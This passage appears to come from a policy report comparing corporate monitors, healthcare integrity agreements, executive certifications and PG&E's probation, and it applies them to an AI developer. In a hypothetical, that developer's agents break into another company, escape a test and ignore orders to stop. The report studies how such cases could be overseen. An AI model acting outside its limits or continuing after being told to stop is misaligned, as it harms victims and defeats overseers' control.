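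That program is the developer's best argument against a monitor. Almost everything the developer has done since the attack counts in its favor, including hiring the outside security firm. Prosecutors could reply that disciplining one manager does not change a culture in which a useful result seemed to justify letting an attack continue for two more days.

The developer's controls are too new to have proved much, and prosecutors wanted a monitor at Stericycle largely because its controls were too new as well. But Galeotti complains that corporate investigations can last for years. If this one did, the developer could reach the settlement with a long record of successful tests. Many of those tests would be of models it no longer used, and might reveal little about how its next model would behave.

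The cost test produces odd results for an AI company, because it depends partly on the loss from the crime and on the company's profits. If the agents stole nothing, the loss may be small even though the attack showed that the developer could not control them. A developer that spends more than it earns also has no profits. Only the developer's size and present risk would then justify an expensive monitor. If the developer took in $20 billion a year, a monitor at the highest estimate for Zimmer would cost less than 0.2 percent of its revenue over the same 18 months. The developer would probably object more to the demands on its researchers' time and to any delay in releasing models, and prosecutors must consider that disruption too.

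A monitor also has to provide something that the certification signed by the developer's leaders does not. An executive can usually find out whether the company is still paying bribes, but the head of an AI company could honestly certify that its controls were effective and be wrong, because a model may behave differently in use than it did in testing. The threat of punishment deters executives from lying but doesn't help them find problems they don't know about, which a monitor with the right technical skills might do.

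On balance, the four factors favor a monitor for this developer, though not overwhelmingly. But under the 2026 policy, prosecutors would probably never apply them. The developer might not qualify for Part I, because it came forward only after the victim had made the attack public. Under 2022 Department of Justice guidance, a report counted as voluntary only if the company had no existing duty to report and made it before disclosure was imminent. A state law that required developers to report such incidents could therefore also stop the report from counting as voluntary. However, the Criminal Division's published version of Part II covers a company whose good-faith report did not meet the formal definition. Under Part II, the developer would get an NPA and a reduced fine, and no monitor.

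A monitor would be likely only if the facts were worse, for example if the developer had deleted its records of the test, refused to cooperate, or let its agents break into several companies after repeated warnings.

Prosecutors have good reason to treat the more forthcoming developer gently. Outsiders often cannot see what happens inside an AI company's tests, so prosecutors depend on companies to report incidents, and fewer companies would do so if reporting were likely to lead to a monitor. This reasoning works best for crimes like bribery, which managers can usually stop if they want to. An AI developer can be honest and cooperative and still not know how to control its agents, and under the 2026 policy that developer would normally avoid a monitor.

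## Healthcare corporate integrity agreements

The inspector general of the US health department can make a healthcare company accept an outside reviewer without a criminal charge, usually through a five-year corporate integrity agreement (CIA). Under the agreement, the company accepts reforms and outside reviews, and the inspector general gives up the right to exclude it from federal health programs over its alleged misconduct.

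### The power to exclude

Federal health programs, including Medicare (mainly for older people) and Medicaid (for people with low incomes), will not pay for anything that an excluded company supplies, orders or prescribes. Many hospitals and laboratories could not survive without that money. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) considers exclusion one of the government's most severe enforcement actions.

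Section 1128 of the Social Security Act makes some exclusions mandatory and others optional. The inspector general must exclude a company convicted of a crime against the health programs or of patient abuse or neglect. If there is no conviction, subsection (b)(7) lets the inspector general decide whether to exclude a company for conduct such as false billing or kickbacks (payments for referring patients). A CIA replaces only optional exclusion, which gives a healthcare company one more reason to avoid a conviction.

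The inspector general can ask for an agreement without first winning a case in court. Officials first gather enough evidence to conclude that the company broke the law, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Office of Inspector General’s Use of Agreements to Protect the Integrity* (2018). The company admits nothing and usually settles with the Department of Justice at the same time. It has more protection than a company under a deferred prosecution agreement. According to HHS-OIG's *Exclusions FAQ*, it can appeal an exclusion to an administrative law judge, then to an appeals board in the health department, and finally to a federal court.

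The inspector general's *Criteria for implementing section 1128(b)(7) exclusion authority* (HHS-OIG, 2016) starts from a presumption in favor of exclusion, which the company can rebut. Officials consider the conduct, how the company behaved during the investigation, what it has done to improve, and its compliance history. But under the criteria, exclusion is often unnecessary if the company will sign an integrity agreement, so in practice the presumption is mostly a bargaining position.

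HHS-OIG's *Fraud Risk and Heightened Scrutiny* ranks five possible outcomes of a fraud settlement by the risk the company poses and counts how often the inspector general chose each. The figures below are for 2022.

| Outcome, from highest to lowest risk | What happens to the company | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Federal health programs stop paying it | 11 |
| Heightened scrutiny | It refuses an agreement, and the government watches it more closely | 1 |
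| Integrity agreement | It accepts reforms and outside review | 37 |
| No further action | It accepts no conditions, but the inspector general can still exclude it later | 193 |
| Release after self-disclosure | It reported itself, and the inspector general gives up the power to exclude it | 6 |

Nearly four in five of these companies therefore settled without any integrity obligations, partly because of the amount of money involved. Since 2014, the inspector general has generally pursued a CIA with a larger company only if the company has cost the programs at least $1 million, though a risk of harm to patients can justify one when the loss is smaller.

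Cases against laboratories can end in exclusion or a CIA. In December 2025, Labtech Diagnostics, which had allegedly paid healthcare providers improperly, agreed to five years of exclusion (HHS-OIG, *Labtech Diagnostics and Joseph Labash Agreed to Be Excluded*, 2025). Three months earlier, Patient Choice Laboratories of Indiana had signed a CIA. Companies can also refuse to sign, as three did in 2025, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims' *HHS-OIG Year In Review*. The inspector general put those three on the heightened scrutiny list, which suggests that the threat of exclusion is not always as serious as the presumption implies.

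The inspector general now shares the power to exclude with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). The health secretary gave CMS that power in July 2026, as Maynard Nexsen's *CMS Granted “Force Multiplier” Exclusion Power as Revocation Volumes Explode* (2026) reported. *Exclusion Authority*, a post by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, questions whether the secretary can do this, since Congress wrote the law with the inspector general in mind. For companies negotiating a CIA, the inspector general's promise not to exclude them is worth less if it does not bind CMS.

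### One laboratory's agreement

HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2025) gives Patient Choice, a laboratory, 90 days to set up most of the required program. The agreement's clauses suggest that the government's main concerns were unnecessary tests and payments for referrals.

The company has to appoint a compliance officer from its senior management who reports directly to the president and can go to the board at any time. The officer cannot be the general counsel or chief financial officer, work under either of them, or do any legal work for the company, presumably because the general counsel has to defend the company and the chief financial officer has to protect its revenue. The officer chairs a compliance committee of senior managers, which meets at least quarterly, reviews policies and training every year, and oversees the company's risk assessment. The committee also has to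 plan what will happen to the compliance program after the five years end.

The board must adopt a resolution about the program each year, and four named executives must certify that their departments comply. Staff, owners and certain contractors receive training in the rules on billing and referrals, and board members receive additional training in how to oversee a healthcare company. Employees can report suspected violations or ask questions through a disclosure program outside their chain of command.

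Some of the clauses change how the laboratory does business. Its order forms must let doctors choose tests individually and must make extra tests opt-in rather than opt-out. Doctors must also provide a diagnosis code and certify that each test is necessary. Every quarter, the laboratory director reviews Medicare claims to find doctors whose ordering looks unusual. These requirements address the cause of the alleged problem more directly than training does, since a badly designed form can lead even a well-trained doctor to order unnecessary tests.

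Patient Choice must also hire an independent review organization and give it all the records and access to staff it needs. The organization must certify its independence and list every job it has done for the laboratory. It must also keep its working papers and drafts, which the inspector general can ask to see.

The laboratory has to tell the inspector general about four kinds of "reportable event":

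- a substantial overpayment by a federal health program
- anything a reasonable person would consider a probable violation of health program laws that carry penalties or exclusion
- hiring a person or firm that the programs have excluded, or must exclude because of a conviction
- filing for bankruptcy

The second of these is the most demanding, because the laboratory cannot wait until it is certain that someone has broken the law.

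CIAs also require an implementation report, usually within about 120 days, and then annual reports. A lawyer or analyst on the inspector general's staff reads these reports and can visit the company. GAO found that visits usually involve two officials and last a day or a day and a half. The officials may inspect training records, meet the board or tour the site.

A company that fails to meet its obligations under a CIA owes stipulated penalties. When GAO studied CIAs, these penalties were the same in every agreement and not negotiable. A company owed $2,500 for each day its annual report was late and $50,000 for a false certification. The inspector general had raised the false certification penalty from $5,000 in about 2012 to show how serious the offense was.

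A material breach is more dangerous for the company because it is a separate ground for exclusion, so the inspector general does not have to prove the original fraud. Material breaches include repeated or flagrant violations, failing to hire a review organization, ignoring a demand for penalties, and failing to correct problems or refund money. The company gets a chance to respond before the inspector general excludes it.

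### How a claims review works

At Patient Choice, the review organization examines claims that Medicare has already paid. It checks whether each test was medically necessary, whether the records support it, and whether the laboratory used the right billing code and received the right amount.

Suppose the reviewers draw 100 paid claims at random from the 50,000 that a laboratory submitted in a year. Medicare paid $200 for each. The reviewers find four tests that the patients did not need, so the laboratory should not have received any of that $800. They find two more that it billed under a code for a costlier test, which brought in an extra $100 each time. The error rate by value is the overpayment divided by the total paid for the sample:

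($800 + $200) ÷ $20,000 = 5 percent

If the sample is typical, Medicare overpaid the laboratory by about $500,000 out of $10 million that year. This estimate is rough because the sample had only 100 claims. Six contained an error, which is consistent with an error rate of about 2 to 13 percent across all claims. A larger sample would narrow this range but require more work from the reviewers.

The laboratory would have to refund what it owed and find out why the errors had happened. It would also have to report any substantial overpayment to the inspector general. The largest stipulated penalty in GAO's study, more than $3 million, was for a hospice company's failure to correct its billing practices after reviews of this kind showed high error rates, which the inspector general's staff confirmed on site visits. HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement Enforcement* reports that in 2015 the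 inspector general excluded a physical therapy practice for six years for a material breach, after the practice's review organization had reported findings in the first year.

### Judging care instead of claims

Because a patient can be badly treated even when the billing claim is accurate, the inspector general has a separate type of agreement for cases where the alleged fraud affected the quality of care. HHS-OIG's *About Corporate Integrity Agreements* says the main feature of this type is an independent quality expert, who monitors how the company treats patients and whether it can prevent, detect and respond to problems.

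In a nursing home, a claims reviewer might check whether a resident received the physical therapy that Medicare paid for. A quality monitor would ask why three residents on the same corridor had fallen in a month, whether the night shift had enough staff, and whether managers had changed anything after the first fall. The monitor can't answer these questions from billing codes and needs clinical judgment, so the company can more easily dispute the findings.

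Enforcement can also be slow. From March 2012 to January 2014, the inspector general sent five letters alleging material breaches to a national chain of clinics that mainly provided dental care to children on Medicaid. The alleged breaches included failures to report serious problems with the quality of care and to train staff. The inspector general did not exclude the chain until September 2014, two and a half years after the first letter. Exclusion cannot protect patients during such a delay, and if clinics close, their patients have to find care elsewhere.

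### How often the inspector general uses the penalties

GAO counted 652 agreements from July 2005 to July 2017, including the smaller agreements used for individual doctors and small businesses. The inspector general demanded stipulated penalties 41 times and collected about $5.4 million, more than half of it from the hospice company. The median demand was $18,000. The companies that signed these agreements paid $19.2 billion in related settlements with the Department of Justice.

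Over the same period, the inspector general sent ten letters alleging material breach, five of them to the dental chain, and excluded four companies, about 0.6 percent of the total, for failing to keep their agreements. The four were the dental chain, a medical equipment supplier, a practice management company and a medical group. Drug manufacturers accounted for 62 percent of the settlement money, but none of the excluded companies was a drug manufacturer or a hospital. The inspector general seems very unlikely to exclude the only maker of an important medicine, and large companies presumably know this.

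Officials told GAO that most companies comply and that the most common failure is a late report. This may well be true, but the inspector general's staff visited few of these companies. They made 211 site visits in 12 years, covering 155 of the 652 agreements, though some of the others were still in effect when the study ended. The company they visited most often, ten times, was one of the four they eventually excluded.

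The inspector general also dropped two lighter types of agreement. One relied on a company's yearly certification that it still had a compliance program, which officials found hard to verify without detailed reports. The other was part of the Department of Justice's settlement, so the inspector general could not enforce it until the Department obtained a court order. A CIA avoids both problems because it requires detailed reports and the inspector general can enforce it directly.

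The inspector general signed 15 CIAs in 2025, slightly fewer than in prior years, according to Bass, Berry & Sims. HHS-OIG's *What's New* (2026) lists at least 11 more between February and mid-November 2026, including one with the testing company Quest Diagnostics. In an earlier CIA, HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2009), Quest promised not to claim legal privilege over at least some of the advice it received. Stericycle did not have to make that concession to its monitor.

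### What an AI developer could adopt

CIAs already deal with AI to a small extent. National Law Review's *OIG Overhauls Corporate Integrity Agreements* (2026) reports that the inspector general now defines generative AI in them and requires healthcare companies to report on their use of it. Several of the clauses could also work for an AI developer, although using an AI system to prepare bills is very different from building one that might break into another company's computers.

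The most useful provision is probably the duty to report probable violations. A settlement could require a developer to report, without waiting for a full investigation, any incident in which a reasonable engineer would think its agents had probably acted outside their authorized limits. The disclosure program and the rules on the compliance officer would also transfer easily. A safety officer who did not answer to the head of product, and could go to the board at any time, could more easily object to a release. A settlement could also change the process that caused the violation, as with the order forms. If a developer's agents had escaped from a test, for example, the settlement might require someone outside the research team to approve each test's internet access before the test started.

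The claims review would be much harder to adapt. Claims are numerous and fairly similar, and Medicare's rules usually settle whether each one is correct. A dangerous action by an AI agent might be very rare, and reviewers might not agree on what counts as one. If it happened once in every 100,000 tasks, a random sample of 100 would have about a one in a thousand chance of including it. A new model could also behave differently from the one reviewers sampled. The quality monitor is a better precedent, because the monitor's job includes judging whether the company can notice and respond to failures that a sample would miss. But a quality monitor can draw on established standards of medical care, whereas a settlement with an AI developer might need new standards or ones borrowed from the developer's safety framework.

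The penalties would need to be much larger. At $2,500 a day, leaving a report unfiled for a year would cost a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue less than 0.005 percent of that revenue.

Larger fines would still not replace exclusion, and no agency has an equivalent power over AI developers. The nearest substitute is a ban on federal contracts. That could seriously threaten a developer that relied on government work, but one that sold mainly to businesses and the public could do without federal contracts. A ban would hurt more if agencies also refused to pay contractors for work done with the developer's models, much as Medicare refuses to pay for tests that an excluded doctor orders. But such a ban would also disrupt every agency and contractor that relied on those models, and the more they relied on them, the less likely the government would be to impose it.

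## Board resolutions and management certifications

The penalties in a corporate integrity agreement (CIA) fall on the company, and a large company can treat them as a cost of doing business. A CIA therefore also makes named people accountable for compliance, by requiring a yearly resolution from the board and certifications from managers.

### What the directors sign

HHS-OIG introduced a new standard corporate integrity agreement (CIA) in early 2026, and its April 2026 agreement with Modern Nuclear, a healthcare company, follows it. The board must include at least one independent member, who cannot be an owner, employee or executive. The board must also ensure that the compliance officer and compliance committee have enough authority, independence and resources, and must periodically evaluate how well the committee assesses risks.

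The board must also meet at least quarterly to review the program. *Inside OIG's New CIA Template* (2026), a guide to the changes by the law firm Arnold & Porter, interprets the new template as requiring the directors to meet with the compliance officer each quarter without managers, lawyers or other employees present. Modern Nuclear's agreement mentions such a session only as an example, so its board could arguably skip it. These sessions are useful because a compliance officer who reports to the chief executive may not want to complain about the chief executive when both are in the room.

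Within 90 days, the board must hire an outside compliance expert with no ties to the company that would make a reasonable person doubt the expert's objectivity. The expert judges whether the whole program works, while an independent review organization tests things like billing claims. The expert reports in the first and fourth years, and the board must respond in writing with a plan to act on any recommendations. In the other three years, the directors may have to rely mostly on what the company's own staff tell them.

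After each year, every director signs a resolution stating that the board "has made a reasonable inquiry into the operations" of the program and has concluded that, to the best of its knowledge, the program is effective. The agreement doesn't define a reasonable inquiry, but the inspector general can ask to see the information the directors relied on. HHS-OIG's April 2025 agreement with the pharmacy chain Walgreens was stricter. Every year, the board's compliance committee had to describe the materials it had reviewed, whether or not anyone asked.

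If the board cannot adopt the resolution, it must explain why in writing and describe what it is doing to put an effective program in place. Because every director has to sign, one director who refuses can force the board to give that explanation.

This arrangement assumes that the directors are separate from the managers. Family Health Care Associates, a small healthcare group in Kentucky, has no board, and its owners carry out the board's duties under its agreement with HHS-OIG. An owner who signs the resolution may be vouching for the oversight of their own business.

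### What the managers sign

At Modern Nuclear, the president, the chief executive and anyone else the inspector general designates must certify each year. The Walgreens agreement has a longer list, including the chief pharmacy officer, the controller, the head of human resources and two vice presidents of retail and pharmacy operations.

Each manager certifies only their own division or department. They state that they have been trained on the requirements, that their job includes ensuring the department's compliance, and that to the best of their knowledge the department complies with the CIA and federal health program rules. They also acknowledge that the company and the United States will rely on the certification. The statement about the manager's job prevents them from arguing later that compliance was someone else's responsibility.

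A manager who knows of a problem can list it as an exception below the certification. A manager who still cannot sign must explain why in writing.

Before signing, managers at Modern Nuclear have to draw on information from their own area, such as performance data and conversations with employees. Walgreens had to go further and write down a process for its executives to follow. The process could specify which reports they had to read, which assessments they had to complete, and which subordinates had to sign certifications first. The two 2026 agreements have no such clause. Omitting it saves paperwork but makes it harder to show that a manager skipped a step.

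At Family Health Care Associates, the compliance officer and chief executive also certify that they have made reasonable inquiry into the contents of each annual report and believe it is accurate. The company must also confirm in the report that it checked anything generative AI helped to write.

A false certification is a material breach, so it can lead to exclusion for up to five years as well as a stipulated penalty. An excluded company can appeal within the health department, but it has to prove that it complied, and it cannot then appeal to a federal court.

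The CIA sets no fine for the person who signed. The signer's main legal risk comes from the general federal law against knowingly lying to the government. Executives can also be personally excluded from federal health programs. Barnes & Thornburg's *HHS OIG Flexes Enforcement Muscle on Corporate Integrity Agreements* describes how Oglethorpe, a healthcare company, breached its 2021 CIA through new violations. The company and its top three executives accepted a ten-year exclusion starting in July 2026.

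### The Justice Department's version

The Department of Justice also requires executives to certify compliance. In November 2025, the telecommunications company TIGO Guatemala signed a two-year deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) over bribes to Guatemalan officials. It was the first corporate DPA for foreign bribery since the Department lifted a pause on such cases, according to Cadwalader's *Millicom Subsidiary Enters into First FCPA Corporate DPA Since FCPA Pause Lifted* (2025).

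On the day the agreement expires, executives of both TIGO Guatemala and its parent company, Millicom, must sign two certifications. In one, the chief executives and chief compliance officers certify that TIGO Guatemala has met its compliance obligations. In the other, the chief executives and chief financial officers certify that TIGO Guatemala has reported any evidence or allegation of further bribery, as the agreement requires. The Department of Justice can treat a false certification as a federal crime, either making a false statement to the government or falsifying records to obstruct an investigation.

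| | Board resolution | Healthcare management certification | Justice Department certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Every director | Senior managers, each for their own department | Chief executives, with compliance or finance chiefs |
| When | Every year | Every year | Once, when the agreement expires |
| Subject | Whether the compliance program is effective | Whether the department complies | Whether the company met its compliance and reporting duties |
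| Main threat to the company if false | Penalty of up to $50,000, or exclusion | Penalty of up to $50,000, or exclusion | Prosecution, including for the original offense |

The Justice Department's threat is stronger, but its certifications come only at the end of an agreement. A yearly certification can reveal a problem while there is still time to fix it. TIGO Guatemala must send prosecutors annual reports, but its executives will not normally sign the certifications until late 2027.

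The Department kept these certifications when it cut back on monitors in 2025, and they may have helped to justify the cutback. Galeotti had argued that they give executives a powerful incentive to comply without a monitor, and prosecutors did not impose one on TIGO Guatemala. It is less clear whether prosecutors will require the same certifications in the shorter non-prosecution agreements that the 2026 policy encourages.

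### Whether signatures change behavior

The main argument for certifications is that they force information up to senior managers. A manager who has to sign will ask subordinates what has gone wrong, and the subordinates know that their answers may reach the government. A signature also makes it harder for the manager to claim ignorance later. The signing requirement also strengthens the compliance officer, who can refuse to sign the annual report until someone fixes a problem.

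Millicom's experience shows both the appeal and the limits of this argument. Millicom reported possible bribery at TIGO Guatemala in 2015, when it owned 55 percent of the company. But the other shareholder controlled the company's operations and kept critical information from Millicom. Prosecutors closed their investigation in 2018, then reopened it in 2020 and found that the crimes had continued. If Millicom's chief executive had been asked to certify TIGO Guatemala's compliance in 2018, he might have demanded the missing records or refused to sign, and a refusal would have warned prosecutors. But he could also have signed "to the best of my knowledge" in good faith and been mistaken.

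That phrase is the main weakness in the wording. Few careful executives would sign anything about a large department without it, but it also makes signing easier for an executive who knows less. The duty to make reasonable inquiry limits this problem for directors and for those who certify the annual report, though lawyers can argue at length about what was reasonable.

Certifications from subordinates can make matters worse. Suppose an executive relies on 100 managers, each with a 99 percent chance of being right about their own team. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is only about 37 percent. The executive can therefore sign in good faith, and have the records to show it, even though at least one manager's certification is probably wrong.

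Sanctions are also rare in the inspector general's record, and the sums can be small. In *Azizulah Kamali, M.D.*, a 2025 case before the HHS Departmental Appeals Board, the inspector general had demanded $22,000 from a doctor. Oglethorpe's exclusion was much more severe, and Barnes & Thornburg compares it to the dental chain's exclusion.

The enforcement record can't show whether certifications work. Sanctions would be rare if certifications made managers honest and careful, but they would also be rare if nobody checked the certifications closely. Comparing companies with and without CIAs would not answer the question either, because the inspector general asks for CIAs from companies it considers riskier.

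### Two certificates for an AI developer

An AI developer could certify many things. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) divide what an auditor might examine into three levels: the model's behavior, the systems around it (such as logging and incident response), and the governance of decisions such as releases. They expect findings about a model's behavior to go out of date fastest, because models and attack methods change.

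Suppose a settlement requires a developer to report every known loss of control over an AI agent to a monitor. Each quarter, the head of research might sign this certificate:

> "Loss of control" means an agent acted outside the written limits of its task, or continued after a person told it to stop. A loss of control is "known" if an automated alert flagged it or an employee noticed it, even if staff later dismissed it. I have reviewed the incident log, and my staff have rechecked every dismissed alert. My division had 12 known losses of control this quarter. We reported each one to the monitor within 72 hours of the first alert or observation, except as listed below. Logging covered every agent we ran, except as listed below.

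The head of research can sign this certification truthfully even if the division has had incidents, because it concerns records that the division already holds or could create. Counting incidents is evidently possible, since OpenAI has reportedly done so for California's attorney general.

The monitor can also check the certificate. Suppose the division's alert system raised 400 alerts in the quarter, and staff reported 12 and dismissed 388. The monitor rechecks a random sample of 60 dismissed alerts and finds three that met the definition. That is 5 percent of the sample, which suggests about 19 unreported incidents among the 388. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 4 to 54, but even three make the certificate wrong. The monitor can show that the developer failed to report without proving that the head of research lied.

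A developer could reduce the certificate's count of known incidents by looking for fewer of them. The sentence about logging is meant to discourage this. The monitor could compare the list of logged agents with the division's computing records, and the incident log with employee complaints, though neither check would find an incident that left no trace.

Now suppose the settlement requires the head of research to sign a much shorter certificate:

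> Our models are safe.

This certification does not define "safe" or specify an agreed level of risk or list of uses. On a strict reading, the head of research probably knows it is false. Gomez and colleagues note that the classifiers developers use to block harmful outputs have measurable failure rates. On a looser reading, the head of research may believe the certification but cannot know that it is true.

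More testing would help less than one might expect. If a model completes 3,000 randomly chosen test tasks without a dangerous action, the developer can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. But if customers give the model a million similar tasks a day, that rate would still allow up to 1,000 dangerous actions daily. Customers may also use the model in ways the tests did not cover.

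The monitor would face the same problem. A year without accidents would not show that the certificate was true, although an accident could show that it was false. The developer's lawyers would probably insist on the wording "to the best of my knowledge, our models are reasonably safe", which describes the executive's opinion and is almost impossible to disprove.

A better certificate would break safety down into duties that the developer can measure. The head of research could certify that the developer ran every test in its safety framework before releasing a model, that the full results are attached, and that no result crossed the framework's limits. A monitor could check each statement. But the developer wrote the framework, so a certificate could be truthful even if the tests were weak or the limits generous.

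The timing would also need to change. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a yearly certificate could cover three or more models. It would make more sense for executives to certify each release beforehand. The directors could still sign a yearly resolution stating that they had read the incident reports and questioned the head of safety in private. But to conclude that the safety program was effective, they would need advice from an outside expert who understood the current models, and two expert reviews in five years would be too few.

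## Criminal probation and court monitoring: PG&E after San Bruno

Executives who sign certifications answer to an agency or to prosecutors. A convicted company may also have to answer to a judge, who can sentence it to probation and require it to accept a monitor. Judges have done this with several companies, including the cruise operator Carnival. Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) supplies gas and electricity in northern and central California. Its probation shows in unusual detail how much a judge can get a company to do.

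### A sentence that a judge supervises

Under the U.S. Code, probation for a felony lasts between one and five years. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Chapter 8*, part of the federal sentencing guidelines, gives two reasons for putting a company on probation. A judge may need to make sure that the company carries out another part of its sentence or takes steps to make further crimes less likely.

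If the company breaks a condition, the judge can continue the probation, lengthen it, change its conditions, or revoke it and impose any other sentence that was available at the original sentencing, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Chapter 7* (2025). Because a company can't be sent to prison, revocation leaves the judge with little more than a fine.

Probation differs from a DPA mainly in that a judge supervises the company. The judge can question the company in open court, hear witnesses and add conditions that prosecutors never requested. Under DPAs, by contrast, prosecutors alone decided whether Stericycle had kept its promises, and the judge in the Fokker case could not insist on a monitor. But a judge gets the powers of probation only after a conviction, and they expire after five years.

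### From gas pipelines to wildfires

On September 9, 2010, a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, a city near San Francisco, and burned for hours while employees tried to shut off the gas. The explosion killed eight people, injured 58 and destroyed 38 homes, according to *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate* (Dalton, 2022). In 2016, a federal jury convicted PG&E of six felonies. Five related to defective records in its gas operations, as Courthouse News reported, and the sixth was for obstructing the federal investigation of the explosion.

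In January 2017, the court sentenced PG&E to five years of probation, the longest term available, and required it to accept a monitor. The monitor was Mark Filip of the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. *Prepared Testimony of Thomas Long and Sylvie Ashford* (2024) reproduces his team's final report, dated November 2021. The monitor's original assignment covered PG&E's compliance and ethics program, its general safety efforts, and 15 technical requirements for its gas business. For example, PG&E had to test the strength of at least 500 miles of pipeline in two years, and it tested 540.

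PG&E's power lines started deadly wildfires while the company was on probation. In October 2017, the first year of probation, fires that state investigators attributed to PG&E killed 22 people. In November 2018, the Camp Fire killed 84 people and destroyed the town of Paradise. PG&E pleaded guilty in June 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter for those deaths, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PG&E didn’t prioritize meaningfully reducing fire risk, monitor says* (2020).

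The court added wildfires to the monitor's job in late 2018 and early 2019, after the Camp Fire and more than a year after the fires of 2017. Under a DPA, adding them might have been harder, since no judge could have widened the mandate of a monitor like Stericycle's.

### How Judge Alsup used his powers

William Alsup, the federal judge supervising the probation, imposed ten new conditions between April 2019 and August 2020. The first five dealt mainly with trees, because falling branches or trunks can start a fire when they hit a live wire. PG&E had to obey every law on clearing vegetation near its lines and meet the targets in its state-approved wildfire plan. Alsup specified that meeting the targets would not excuse breaking the law. He also ordered the monitor to make regular, unannounced inspections and to question workers in the field.

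PG&E had complained that it could not find enough contractors to cut trees. Alsup told it to hire and train its own crews if necessary, and barred it from paying dividends until it complied with the vegetation laws. The dividend ban suited a utility because it put pressure on shareholders without cutting off anyone's electricity.

In May 2019, the judge overseeing PG&E's probation ordered the company's directors and senior executives to visit San Bruno and Paradise and meet victims. He also required a board committee to track wildfire safety and report to the full board, in writing and orally, at least every quarter.

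The conditions he added in August 2020 were more technical:

- **Inspectors:** PG&E had to hire about 30 inspectors of its own to check contractors' tree work while it was under way.
- **Age of parts:** It had to record or estimate the age of critical parts on transmission towers in areas with a high fire threat, and work out how long they would last.
- **Worn hardware:** It had to set a 90-day deadline for replacing certain tower hardware that had lost nearly half its material. The hardware included C-hooks, and state authorities had blamed a worn C-hook for the Camp Fire.

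After the 2017 fires, Alsup proposed the condition that might have helped most. It would have required PG&E to turn off power before a windstorm on any line that still had hazardous trees beside it. PG&E objected strongly, partly because its customers depended on electricity. Alsup reluctantly dropped the condition but kept urging the company to turn off those lines.

PG&E later adopted a shutoff program voluntarily. According to Alsup, its distribution lines (the local lines that serve customers) started no fires in 2019, despite severe windstorms. Photographs after the storms showed hundreds of trees and branches lying on lines that PG&E had turned off. However, a high-voltage transmission line started the Kincade Fire that year. Customers complained about the shutoffs, and PG&E relaxed its criteria to leave more lines on. In September 2020, a tree fell on a live PG&E distribution line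 in a windstorm and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people.

One argument for imposing the condition is that PG&E would then have needed Alsup's permission to relax the criteria. But a judge who orders blackouts also becomes responsible for people who rely on electric medical equipment, and PG&E failed to warn some of them before shutoffs in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Alsup also had no staff of engineers to decide which lines to turn off. It is easier for a court to order a company to hire 30 inspectors than to take over a decision about the power supply.

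Alsup also used hearings to establish facts. On the day the Dixie Fire started in July 2021, a PG&E worker twice radioed his dispatcher that a tree had fallen on the line and started a fire. At a hearing nine weeks later, the worker testified that it might have been lightning. Weather records showed clear skies for at least a week before the fire, and state fire investigators later confirmed that the tree had caused it. A monitor who only read PG&E's reports might never have discovered the contradiction.

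### What the monitor found

The monitor began field inspections in the summer of 2019. His July letter to Alsup described more than 400 cases in which contractors had failed to trim or remove hazardous trees, the Associated Press reported. In three of these cases, the tree was touching a power line or within a foot of one. In at least one other case, a contractor had falsely reported dealing with a dangerous tree, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco.

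PG&E rewrote its instructions and retrained its workers, and the results improved. The table uses figures from the monitor's final report. "Enhanced" work is a more thorough program that each year covered less than a tenth of PG&E's lines in areas with a high fire threat. Most of the other lines in those areas received only routine work.

| What the monitor measured | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
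| Trees still out of compliance after enhanced work | 1.4% (fall only) | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Trees still out of compliance after routine work | 2.1% (fall only) | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Share of enhanced work done on the riskiest tenth of lines | 18.6% | 6.3% | 82.8% |
| Distribution poles with a fault that PG&E's inspectors had missed | 12% | 48% (only 94 poles) | 27% |

The monitor estimated that PG&E missed about 60,000 trees in 2021, a miss rate of 1.4 percent, which implies that more than four million trees stood close enough to hit its lines. He doubted that a manufacturer of car brakes would accept a miss rate of about 1.5 percent.

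The third row is the best evidence that the monitor made a difference. In 2019 and 2020, PG&E cleared enough miles to meet its state targets, but most of them were not on the lines its own models ranked as riskiest. The monitor reported this to Alsup in October 2020. A year later, more than four-fifths of the work was on the riskiest lines. PG&E's new chief risk officer deserves some of the credit, since he set up a committee that fall to review where the company did its wildfire work. But the monitor had identified the problem, which a regulator that only counted miles would have missed.

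PG&E had a different problem with its poles and wires, where it could find faults much faster than it could repair them. In 2019, its inspections of about 685,000 distribution poles, 50,000 transmission structures and 200 substations produced 673,968 repair orders. The backlog then grew by more than 60,000 orders a year. By June 2021, PG&E had 516,511 repairs outstanding, and in July it estimated that clearing them would cost over $3 billion. It generally kept up with the most urgent repairs but had no clear plan for the rest.

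One rotten crossarm shows what could happen when PG&E delayed a less urgent repair. An inspector reported it in August 2019, and PG&E was supposed to fix it by February 2020. The job had its permits and was ready to start that April. In September, a crew leader asked for it to be done before the 2021 fire season. The crossarm broke in June 2021 and started a fire, which stayed small. At the time, 886 other repairs that can prevent fires were overdue on the same circuit.

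PG&E had known about the crossarm for almost two years, so more inspections would not have helped here. It also sent staff to recheck faults it had not yet repaired, which took them away from inspecting and repairing other equipment. A monitor's list of faults makes the public safer only if somebody has the money, the workers and a deadline to fix them.

The gas business, which was the reason for the monitorship, did much better. PG&E had met most of the technical requirements and made substantial progress on the others. No gas pipeline explosion had killed or injured a customer since San Bruno. That is encouraging, though such explosions are rare and some of the reforms had begun before the monitor arrived. The monitor worried that PG&E was moving its best gas managers to wildfire work. The company also had five chief executives and at least 45 different directors during the monitorship,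 so he often had to persuade new people to continue their predecessors' plans.

### The judge's assessment and PG&E's reply

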